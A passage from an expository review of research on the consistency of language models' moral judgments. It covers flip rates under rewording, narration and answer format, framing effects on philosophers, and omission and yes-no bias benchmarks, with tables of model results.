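A tester who doesn't want to rely on a moral premise can ask the model to supply it. Knobe describes a conflict of this kind in his own reactions to a well-known framing experiment. He has contrary intuitions about the two wordings, but he is also sure that the wording can't make a difference. These three can't all be right. Similarly, if a model's answers forbid the injection, permit switching off the ventilator, and include the principle that killing is no worse than letting die in such cases, at least one answer is wrong, whichever moral view is correct.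 But the mistake might be only in the principle, and both verdicts might be correct.

### If there is no correct answer

Some philosophers deny that moral questions have correct answers. In the simplest version of expressivism, calling an act wrong expresses disapproval, much like booing. A boo can't be false, so on this view the model's two answers about the dog can't show that it said anything false.

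The two answers would still be bad advice, since the man can't act on both. Horvath discussed a related objection with another reader, who doubted that intuitions are evidence of moral truth. Horvath conceded that his research assumes some form of cognitivism, the view that moral judgments can be true or false. But he argued that bias would be a problem even if intuitions only revealed our own commitments, because it would often prevent us from seeing what those commitments are. An expressivist can similarly say that at least one of the model's answers about the dog doesn't fit the standards the model is supposed to apply. That is a fault in an adviser, though not an error about a moral fact.

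Error theorists believe that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that all of them are false, because nothing is really forbidden or permitted. They can accept that at least one of the model's answers is wrong. But they would say the same about a model that never contradicted itself, so they learn nothing from the check.

A more common view is that some moral questions have more than one acceptable answer. This may mean only that reasonable people can disagree on the same evidence, as Snoswell and colleagues hold about most complex moral problems. The argument still works in that case, because two people can both be reasonable in their views about the dog while one of them is mistaken, just as two careful doctors can reach different diagnoses.

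An inconsistency may also mean that neither answer is better than the other, perhaps because the case lies on a vague boundary. If there is no fact about whether a particular dog's death would be wrong, neither "yes" nor "no" is incorrect. The model's mistake, if it made one, was to sound sure instead of saying that the case could go either way.

Questions with no correct answer lower the minimum error rate that conflicts can prove. If a share *d* of the pairs conflict and a share *u* have no correct answer, all the pairs without a correct answer might be among the conflicts, so only the remaining conflicts prove an error. The minimum falls from *d*/2 to (*d* − *u*)/2, or to zero if *u* is larger than *d*. For example, if 20% of pairs conflict and 15% have no correct answer, the minimum falls from 10% to 2.5%.

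Conflicts probably cluster in borderline cases. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing has less influence on strongly held attitudes, and that many of the experiments use dilemmas where the right answer is very hard to see. A tester who wants to prove that a model makes moral errors should therefore include questions that hardly anyone finds difficult, such as whether torturing a child for fun is wrong. If the model changes its answer to a question like that, the change can't be explained by the case being borderline.

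### Slips and considered views

A model's answer can differ from its judgment, just as people who know left from right sometimes say the wrong one. The model may reason its way to one verdict and then print the other, or random sampling may produce an unlikely word at the wrong moment. Some models also have answering habits that have little to do with the question. *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) found that the models tested tended to say yes and did not give stable answers. A "yes" from a model like that is poor evidence of what it would conclude about the question.

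Chance alone can produce many contradictions. If a model says yes 60% of the time whatever the wording, two independent answers will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Fluri and colleagues note that averaging over several answers makes a randomized model more consistent, but add that nobody should trust a model for high-stakes decisions if randomness often makes it contradict itself.

If the tester claims only that the model gave at least one wrong answer, it doesn't matter whether that answer was a slip. The man with the dog received it and might have acted on it. The limits on the error rate also hold for the answers the model gave, however it produced them. But to claim that the model has poor moral judgment, the tester must first rule out slips.

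Researchers take similar precautions with people. In a later study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman threw out any answer to a trolley case given in under four seconds. They also made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. The equivalent for a model would be to let it reason at length, ask it several times, and vary the form in which it has to answer. A contradiction that persists under these conditions is much harder to dismiss as a slip.

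### When inconsistency is reasonable

Suppose a historian has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that careful historians make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that the book surely contains some errors. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every claim in the book is right, the preface is wrong. Yet she seems reasonable, and she would be less so if she deleted the preface and claimed to be infallible. The logician David Makinson described this *preface paradox* in 1965.

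If the historian's book makes 300 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She should therefore be confident of each claim and also confident that at least one is false.

The historian's inconsistency does show that she has a false belief somewhere, as she says herself. But the example also shows that an adviser's inconsistency doesn't prove it should have answered differently. A model that gives a thousand moral verdicts and adds that some of them are probably wrong is inconsistent in the same harmless way. Training it to leave out that admission would make it more consistent but less honest.

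This excuse is weaker when there are fewer claims. If *n* claims can't all be true, at most *n* − 1 of them are, so their average probability can't exceed 1 − 1/*n*. For the historian's 300 claims and her preface, the limit is 99.7%, so she can be highly confident in each. For a yes and a no to the same question, the limit is 50%, so a model that sounds sure of both is overconfident in at least one.

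An inconsistency among many judgments proves that at least one is wrong, but it's a weaker sign of bad judgment than a direct contradiction. Suppose a model ranks seven acts from bad to worse by comparing each with the next, and then says that the first is worse than the last. Its seven comparisons can't all be true, but each could still have about an 86% chance of being right.

Moral dilemmas are a different kind of exception. Suppose a woman has promised to be with her father when he dies and with her daughter during childbirth. Both happen on the same night in different cities. A model might say that it would be wrong to miss the death and also wrong to miss the birth. Some philosophers would call this a contradiction, because she can't be at both and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others believe in genuine dilemmas, where a person does wrong whatever she chooses. On their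 view, both answers may be true.

A tester who treats those two answers as incompatible therefore assumes that genuine dilemmas don't exist. But the existence of dilemmas would make only this pattern of answers consistent. If the model's answer changes from "it would be wrong to miss the birth" to "it wouldn't be wrong" when the woman rephrases her question, the two answers contradict each other whether or not dilemmas exist.

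### Experts who fail the same tests

Professional philosophers do badly on some of these checks too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral cases in different orders. The cases included the trolley problem, comparisons of active and passive harm, and pairs where the same conduct, such as drunk driving, kills someone in one case and does no harm in the other. The order influenced the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's.

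Schwitzgebel and Cushman then looked for conditions in which expertise would help. Their second study, published in 2015, had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one case, someone can flip a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker in front of it. A third version replaced the push with a lever that drops the victim onto the track.

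Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The switch averaged 3.2 when they saw it first and 4.2 when they had just read about the push or the drop. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who read about the switch first, 24% gave it the same rating as the push, compared with 45% of those who read about the push first. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated their two cases alike rose from 26% to 56% when the switch came second. The shift was larger than among the other philosophers, but not by a statistically significant amount.

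The wording effect was even larger. Participants chose between two programs for a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. They also faced a similar choice about a nuclear accident. One scenario said how many people would "die", and the other said how many would "be saved". When the first scenario was about deaths, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when it was about people saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%.

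Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they spent on the trolley cases but didn't reduce any of these effects. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these problems, or said they already had stable opinions about them, did no better.

One of the earlier findings failed to replicate. In 2012, the order of the cases seemed to influence whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to save others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In the second study, 59% accepted the doctrine after seeing the switch case first and 62% after seeing it second.

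Some evidence also favors experts. Horvath and Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Overall, the framing affected both groups, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. But in a separate analysis of the shark case, framing the choice as saving or killing made a significant difference only to laypeople. Wiegmann acknowledged that this result would not survive a correction for the number of tests, although he would still bet on it.

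The philosophers may not have been wrong about the disease. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", and "600 people will die" to mean "at least 600". In that case the program with the certain outcome is better under the first description and worse under the second, so it makes sense to prefer it only under the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect when people read it second, but their choices moved closer to an even split. Experts, who presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact, should also have been less affected.

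Both programs save 200 people on average, so if only the expected number of survivors matters, either choice is permissible. A philosopher with this view could take the gamble under one description and refuse it under the other without making a false moral claim. Her switch would still be odd, since she would hardly give the wording as her reason. If there is a single right choice, however, a large share of the philosophers got it wrong. The 79% and 32% who gambled average to about 55%, so about 55% of the first answers were mistaken if gambling is wrong, and about 45% if it is right.

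If experts fail these tests too, failing them doesn't show that a model is a worse adviser than an expert, and the model may still have what makes experts worth consulting. Arguably, an ethicist's skill lies in building and criticizing arguments, which a quick rating of a trolley case doesn't measure. A model's defenders could say the same about its ability to reason. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found their result surprising. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make the trolley problem famous, to judge two cases equivalent when she sees them in one order and different when she sees them in the other.

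But a wrong answer is still wrong if ethicists make the same mistake. Their failures mostly undermine the use of expert verdicts as an answer key. If a model's makers claim it has superhuman moral judgment, being swayed by wording as easily as the experts are counts against that claim.

### Choosing how to repair an inconsistency

Developers who find an inconsistency will probably want to remove it. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue that correcting a bias always involves a normative choice about what to replace it with. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians if it carries on and one person if it turns left. A car with a bias towards inaction will hit the three, and this is no more neutral than turning.

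The same problem arises with the dog. Developers can make the model consistent by having it always say that killing the dog is wrong, or always say that it isn't. The contradiction doesn't help them choose, because it doesn't show which answer was wrong. Suppose the model that contradicted itself on 20 of 100 pairs got all its other answers right, so that its error rate was 10%. Once the developers settle all 20 conflicts, the model will pass every check, whether or not they settled them correctly. Its error rate could fall to zero if they were right every time, or double to 20% if they were wrong every time.

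Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should remove such biases at all. They argue that many biases are useful shortcuts, and that how well a shortcut works depends on the situation. For example, a doctor may describe a treatment in terms of survival to give a patient hope. Developers could keep the biases that work well in practice, but someone would have to decide what counts as working well, and people in different circumstances would decide differently.

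This is more convincing for some biases than for others. When a model prefers acting under one wording and not acting under another, any repair requires taking a side on a question that divides ethicists. Dentella and colleagues also mention two treatments, one with 10% mortality and one with 90% survival. These are equally good, and a model that always rates them equally has not taken a controversial moral position. A doctor may still choose the kinder phrase when talking to the patient without believing that one treatment is better.

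## Rewording, narration and question format

An invariance check on a moral adviser can be simple. Suppose a woman tells a model that she skipped her brother's wedding because he had invited a man who used to bully her, and asks whether she was wrong. A tester can add that it rained that day, which has no bearing on whether she should have gone, and see whether the model's answer changes.

To measure how often such changes matter, the tester makes one change in each of many cases, has people read a sample of the new texts to confirm that nothing relevant is different, and calculates the share of verdicts that change, which researchers call the *flip rate*. Only a flip rate above the noise floor shows that the changes mattered.

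### Quarrels from Reddit

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran this kind of check on 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. People had posted them between January and March 2025 to ask other members who was in the wrong. The forum has five standard answers: the narrator is to blame, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. The models had to choose from equivalent options.

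Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three had surface edits that removed an unimportant sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Two retold the story, one as a first-person dilemma with no trace of Reddit and the other in the third person, with the narrator called "the main person". The other six each added a remark that might sway the reader.

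Two people read 100 of the altered texts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict. One saw unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and their published rate of agreement implies that only one text was on both lists. Most of the changes were small, such as a shift in tone, but the readers' disagreement shows how hard it is to confirm that a rewrite made only the intended changes.

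The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all released between September 2024 and April 2025. Each judged the original posts three times and every altered version once, at a temperature of 0.4. This produced 129,156 judgments of altered posts, and the researchers compared each one with the majority verdict on the original. The noise floor was the share of original posts on which the three verdicts were not all the same.

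| Model | Surface edits | Retelling | Added remarks | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits do little more than chance would. That is too kind to GPT-4.1, whose flip rate was almost double its floor. It is probably too kind to others as well, because a post counts towards the floor if any of three verdicts differs, while an altered post has only one chance to differ from the majority.

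If a model gives its less likely verdict on a post 10% of the time, three verdicts will not all match 27% of the time, but a fourth will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time. When a model's verdicts vary between only two options, the comparable floor is between one third and two thirds of the published floor, or about 3% to 6% for the four models together. Surface edits therefore probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred. Only DeepSeek's verdicts varied enough for chance to explain all of its surface flips.

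Retelling the story had an effect well above the baseline, however it was measured. In about 38% of the dilemmas, the AI's judgment stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the story was retold.

### What a narrator's voice tells the reader

If retelling a story never changes the right verdict, a flip rate of 24.3% means that at least 12% of the compared answers were wrong, by the *d*/2 limit. But changing the narration from first to third person may change the right verdict.

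When a man writes "my sister screamed at me for no reason", a sensible reader wonders what the sister would say. If an anonymous writer reports that the sister screamed at him for no reason, the claim looks more like an established fact. A narrator's own voice can also convey remorse or contempt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even careful retellings can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem, and that these changes can matter morally.

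When the accounts were put in the third person, verdicts that blamed only the narrator and verdicts that blamed only the other side both became rarer, and the models more often blamed everyone or no one. This doesn't fit the idea that the models were sensibly discounting one-sided testimony, because narrators should then have done better in that version, where their claims no longer came from an interested party. The instructions for the third-person version called for "clear and neutral language", which may well make the two sides of a quarrel look more alike.

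The retold versions also had different answer options. The models judged whether the narrator was "the asshole" in the original posts, but whether the narrator was at fault in the retellings. These questions can have different answers, since hardly anyone would call a man an asshole for forgetting to pass on a phone message, even though he is at fault.

The first-person retelling suggests that such differences account for much of the result. The original posts were already in the first person, so this version kept the same point of view, but it still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. A cleaner test would change only the pronouns, keep the tone and answer options fixed, and tell the model both times that the facts are not in dispute.

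Other experiments put the model inside the story. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o's average moral score was 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when it was told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 when it was told to imagine being the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's scores moved in the same directions. Models also did worse on the high-stakes dilemmas in *CLASH* (2025) when the questions were in the first person. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cast 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as androids in scenes from a video game. Nine of the 12 behaved significantly differently in the full scene, with its images and dialogue, than in a bare text version.

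These are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because an instruction to be the narrator gives the model a reason to take the narrator's side, and an android under orders may have duties that a bystander lacks. They do show that a model's opinion of someone else's conduct is a poor predictor of what the model itself will do.

### Remarks that might sway a judge

Some of the six added remarks carry evidence, so they are not a pure invariance check either. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator. "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is weaker evidence, but those people may know things that the post leaves out. A model that changes its verdict after such a remark could be updating sensibly or being swayed by rhetoric, and the 10.8% flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

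Reports that other people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong also received more blame, by 1.9 points.

One man wrote that caffeine gives his girlfriend severe anxiety and that he had questioned her when she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey. Three of the four models said no one was at fault. The altered post dropped his closing question about whether he was in the wrong and ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Three of the four models then blamed him, and Claude called him paternalistic.

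A model that simply flattered its users would have done the opposite. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. But the edit also removed the man's doubt about himself. In another of their examples, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", which expressed remorse. Whether remorse makes someone less blameworthy is a moral question, and a tester who expects the same verdict with and without it is assuming that it doesn't.

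### Close calls

The models changed their minds most often about cases they had found hard to begin with. To measure this, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of the original posts 15 times and calculated the *normalized entropy* of its verdicts:

NE = −(1 / log *K*) Σₖ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ,

where *K* = 5 is the number of possible verdicts and *p*ₖ is the share of answers that gave verdict *k*. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it gives all five equally often. Twelve verdicts of one kind and three of another give about 0.31. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek 0.157.

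The predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% when the entropy was about 0.05, and 35% to 55% when it was 0.4. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so repeated questioning gives a useful warning of flips but misses many of them.

The original verdict also helped predict whether a judgment would flip. Verdicts that no one or everyone was at fault flipped most often, at 54% and 51%, compared with 30% for blaming the narrator and 9% for blaming the other side. More than half of the original verdicts blamed the other side alone, so these rates look too high to fit the overall rate of 12.4%, and their ranking is more trustworthy than their exact values.

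Of the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all, which is what the person asking wants to know. The share was 28% for GPT-4.1 and 78% for Qwen. In a close case, a flip from "no one" to "everyone" may be between two acceptable answers. But people have little reason to consult anyone about easy cases, so those who ask a model for advice probably bring it a disproportionate number of hard ones.

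van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that retelling a story makes the models' explanations more confident as well. The effect is tiny. In the third person, the balance of confident over doubtful words rose by 0.08 per 100 words, or about one word in 1,200, and no user would notice that in a single paragraph.

### The form of the answer

The researchers also kept the story fixed and varied the instructions. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One variant asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions into the *system prompt*, where the company that runs a service normally puts its general instructions to the model. In the last variant, the model received only the story and could reply in any form.

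On 100 unaltered posts, the first two variants changed 22.8% and 22.5% of verdicts, and the free-form variant changed 55%. Across all 1,200 original and altered texts, only 35.7% of model-text pairs had the same verdict in all three variants.

That last figure is largely due to the free-form replies, which contain no labels, so another model had to read each reply and assign one. Its labels matched those of two human readers only 48% and 56% of the time, while the two readers matched each other 68% of the time. Many of the apparent changes of verdict may therefore be labelling mistakes. Across the three formats that required a label (the standard prompt and the first two variants), each model's verdicts agreed on 59% to 68% of the texts.

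This is still poor, but it doesn't quite support the claim that the format matters more than anything else. The sample has equal numbers of texts from four kinds of verdict, so the fragile "no one" and "everyone" verdicts make up a much larger share of it than they do of the forum. It also has no published noise floor. The 22.8% here and the 7.5% for surface edits therefore don't measure the same thing.

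The share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% under the standard prompt to 9.2% in free-form replies, and 21% of the free-form replies to unaltered posts gave no verdict. The labelling model was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the narrator at all than at choosing among five labels, so labelling errors are less likely to explain this drop. Most people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot simply type it in, and they are much less likely to be told they were wrong than a benchmark with fixed options would suggest.

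Letting a model reason at length before answering hardly helped. With extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave consistent answers across the three labelled formats on 69.2% of texts, compared with 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of V3, was consistent on 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% compared with 58.9%, but the two models also differ in other ways.

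### Preferences that came from the labels

Oh and Demberg show that relying on one question format can mislead researchers. They repeated an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that had asked models which people a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, mostly answered "Case 1" regardless of what the case described. It had appeared to prefer the old to the young because Case 1 spared the old in about three quarters of the dilemmas that pitted old against young. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose "(B)", and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

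They then balanced the cases and tested four open models on them with 16 versions of the prompt. The largest, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, changed 20% of its choices when the labels became letters and 37% when the two labels swapped places. It gave the same choice in all 16 versions in only 12.6% of cases. Smaller models were less consistent, and Llama 2 7B never gave the same choice in all 16.

Oh and Demberg don't report results for repeating an identical prompt, but some of their changes were trivial. Putting two vertical bars between the instruction and the cases changed about 11% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, so chance alone would probably change not much more than that, and the labels had an effect of their own. The 12.6% is less bad than it sounds, because if each of the 15 other versions had an independent 10% chance of changing the answer, only about 21% of answers would stay the same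 across all of them.

The large model was more consistent when the difference between the options was larger. Oh and Demberg looked at cases in which the two options differed in only one respect, and compared answers across three versions of the prompt at a time. On average, Llama 3.1 70B was inconsistent in 16% of the choices between people and pets, 22% of those between more and fewer lives, and 70% of those between men and women. Random choices would be inconsistent 75% of the time. The model's choices between men and women were therefore close to random, as one might expect from a judge who thinks sex is irrelevant but has to choose.

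### A utilitarian turn that depended on the prompt

In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked OpenAI models whether to sacrifice one person to save several, either by pulling a lever to divert a trolley or by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. They reported more utilitarian answers, those in favor of the sacrifice, from the reasoning model o1-mini than from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before it replies. They took this as evidence that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

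In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two newer reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini. The original prompt read "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time. When Himmelreich described the scenario instead of naming it, GPT-4o said yes every time, and when asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, it said yes 99% of the time. With either rewording, all four models gave utilitarian answers at least 94% of the time.

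GPT-4o seldom answered "no" to the original prompt. In 69% of its replies, it refused or gave no clear answer, which a researcher who counted only "yes" answers would mistake for a moral objection. Himmelreich attributes these replies to the words "Should I", which can make a request for advice look like something the model should decline. Those words can't be the whole explanation, because the version that described the scenario apparently kept them.

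"Is it permissible?" and "Should I?" aren't strictly equivalent, because pulling the lever may be permissible without being what someone should do. Answering yes to the first and no to the second is not a contradiction, so comparing a model's answers when the problem is named and when it is described is the better invariance check. GPT-4o failed that check.

Some of the original finding held in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini favoured pushing in 71% of replies and o3 in 43%, while the two models without extended reasoning never did. But when Himmelreich asked whether pushing was permissible, GPT-4o-mini said yes 92% of the time, more often than either reasoning model did.

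Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's answers to an identical prompt changed over time. On March 5, it answered yes to the original trolley prompt in 30% of 1,000 replies. Nine days later, the same version answered yes in 14 of 100. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that wide. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters, which operate outside the model. A tester who measures the noise floor one week and asks the altered questions the next could easily mistake such a change for an effect of wording, so it is safer to ask the original and altered questions in the same session.

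Newer models have been steadier over longer periods, though not all of them. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how often models gave the same answer to identical moral prompts at different times. A Claude Haiku model gave the same answer 97.5% of the time over four weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8% over two weeks, and a model listed as Luna, at a temperature of 1, 85.6% over three to fourteen days. Luna's average leaning across the questions barely changed, so a study that published only averages would miss this instability.

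### Shorter questions and newer models

An earlier study reached a more favourable conclusion. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) put about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics to GPT-4o and several open models, including Llama 3 70B. They found the large models fairly consistent across rewordings, translations and open-ended versions of a question. On paraphrases, these models were about as consistent as the 81 human participants, or more so.

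This is compatible with what van Nuenen and Sachdeva found two years later. Moore and colleagues asked one-sentence questions, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. Rewording such a question is most like making a surface edit in the Reddit experiment, and those edits also changed few verdicts. A short question also has no narrator whose tone a rewrite could alter. And most of their questions could only be answered with support or opposition, so an answer had fewer alternatives to switch to than with five kinds of blame.

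They also measured something other than flips. Their measure is built on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a distance between two sets of answer probabilities *P* and *P*′:

*D*(*P*, *P*′) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*P*′ ‖ *M*),

where *M* is the average of the two and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. A model whose probability of "yes" falls from 51% to 49% has reversed its likeliest verdict, but the distance is only about 0.0003. A fall from 95% to 55% reverses nothing and gives 0.17. A model that is nearly undecided can therefore look consistent on this measure and fragile in a count of flips.

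The two studies agree on hard cases. Moore and colleagues found that models were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones. Llama 3 gave consistent answers to related questions about women's rights but nearly reversed its position between questions about euthanasia.

For more recent models, the best evidence on rewording is encouraging but limited. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on 100 short scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Ten of the scenarios came in two wordings. Every model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of the ten, whether or not it reasoned first. When Madur asked each question three times, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so a single changed verdict among the ten pairs could easily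 be chance.

Ten pairs are too few to rule out a serious weakness in any one model. A model that flipped on a quarter of all pairs would still have about a 24% chance of showing no more than one flip in ten. It is less likely that the test missed such a weakness in all five models. But Madur wrote the scenarios himself, and no independent ethicists checked them. The test also left out the long first-person stories and changes of answer format that had caused most of the problems in older models.

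Switching reasoning on changed the majority answer in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. The models more often kept their verdict and changed the ethical theory they cited for it.

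## Action, omission and the word "no"

A model can contradict itself by giving the same answer to two questions. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) uses the example of a driver who has hit a deer. The deer lies badly injured on a forest road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether the driver will have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether the driver will stop the friend.

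If the model says no to the first question, the deer stays alive and goes on suffering. If it says no to the second, the deer dies quickly. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| Have your friend kill it? | Stop your friend? | What happens to the deer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It dies both times | Consistently for killing it |
| No | Yes | It lives both times | Consistently against killing it |
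| No | No | It lives, then dies | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | It dies, then lives | Action bias |

A "no" to the first question may reflect a judgment against killing animals or a general bias against intervening, and only the second question can show which. *Omission bias* is a preference for not acting that persists when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped.

Treating "no, no" as a mistake assumes that killing is no worse than letting die. The two versions may also differ in whether someone with authority has already made a decision. Lee and colleagues had a language model write their scenarios and told it never to give the friend's role to a boss or commander, because a "no" might then express obedience. But they allowed hospital ethics committees in that role. If such a committee has already scheduled a treatment, a sensible adviser has a reason not to stop it that didn't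 exist while the committee was still waiting for a decision.

### People and models on the same dilemmas

Psychologists first observed omission bias in people. In 1990, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that uncertainty about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested language models for the same bias and compared them with 285 people in the United States and, in a later experiment, with nearly 500 people. In many of the dilemmas, which involved subjects such as assisted suicide, a ransom and the killing of a tyrant, following a moral rule meant giving up a greater benefit. The models preferred inaction more strongly than the people did.

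Cheung and colleagues also found a bias unrelated to acting. They reworded the questions so that "yes" meant the choice that "no" had meant before. A consistent judge would make the same choice under either wording. The rewording shifted people's choices by about 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7, and most of the models leaned towards "no". Because of this *yes-no bias*, a model may give different advice to someone who asks "Should I report her?" than to someone who asks "Should I keep quiet?"

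To look for a cause, the researchers compared models with and without *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and concluded that fine-tuning probably produces both biases. This is plausible because developers train assistants to decline harmful requests, and a model could learn from this to decline in general. But fine-tuning teaches a model many things, and the comparison doesn't show which of them produces the biases.

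### Omission bias in 218 paired scenarios

Lee and colleagues wanted more paired stories than the 13 that Cheung and colleagues had used. They started with 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection, MoralChoice, and GPT-5 rewrote them into 657 usable pairs like the two about the deer. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, in the role of a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. The researchers kept the 218 pairs in which the model consistently favoured one outcome in at least one role and the opposite outcome in at least one other.

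They put both versions of each pair to eight models in separate calls and required a bare yes or no:

| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
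| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias and by far the most action bias. Its verdict on the outcome changed in 29% of the pairs, compared with about 16% for Llama 3.1 70B, which had nearly twice Gemini's omission bias. A developer who tracked only omission bias would rank Gemini first and might make a hesitant model interfere too often while trying to improve it.

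In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. However, most of these models are old or small, and the way the researchers selected scenarios raises the rates. Across the eight models, omission bias averaged about 30% on the 218 chosen pairs, 17% on a random draw from all 657, and 12% on a sample of the excluded pairs. The chosen pairs are useful for exposing the bias, but they give a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

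The benchmark also can't separate omission bias from yes-no bias, because "no" means inaction in every question. A model that always said "no" would have an omission bias of 100%, and one that always said "yes" would get 100% in the action-bias column.

Lee and colleagues tested four prompt changes meant to reduce omission bias. On average, the bias fell when they asked the models to reason step by step, or to state a general moral principle before considering the question. It rose when they asked the models to give a tentative answer and then the best case against it, or to imagine the situation with the default reversed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits early to inaction then finds reasons for it. But the principle prompt also forbade the words "yes" and "no" in the first stage, so it might have worked partly by weakening the models' preference for one of those words.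 The two successful prompts made the models more consistent on average, but also increased action bias.

### "They should" and "they should not"

In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal that "they should" do something, and separately with a proposal that "they should not" do it. Elkins and Chun also tested longer versions of each proposal, and collected 30 answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, for about 27,000 decisions in total.

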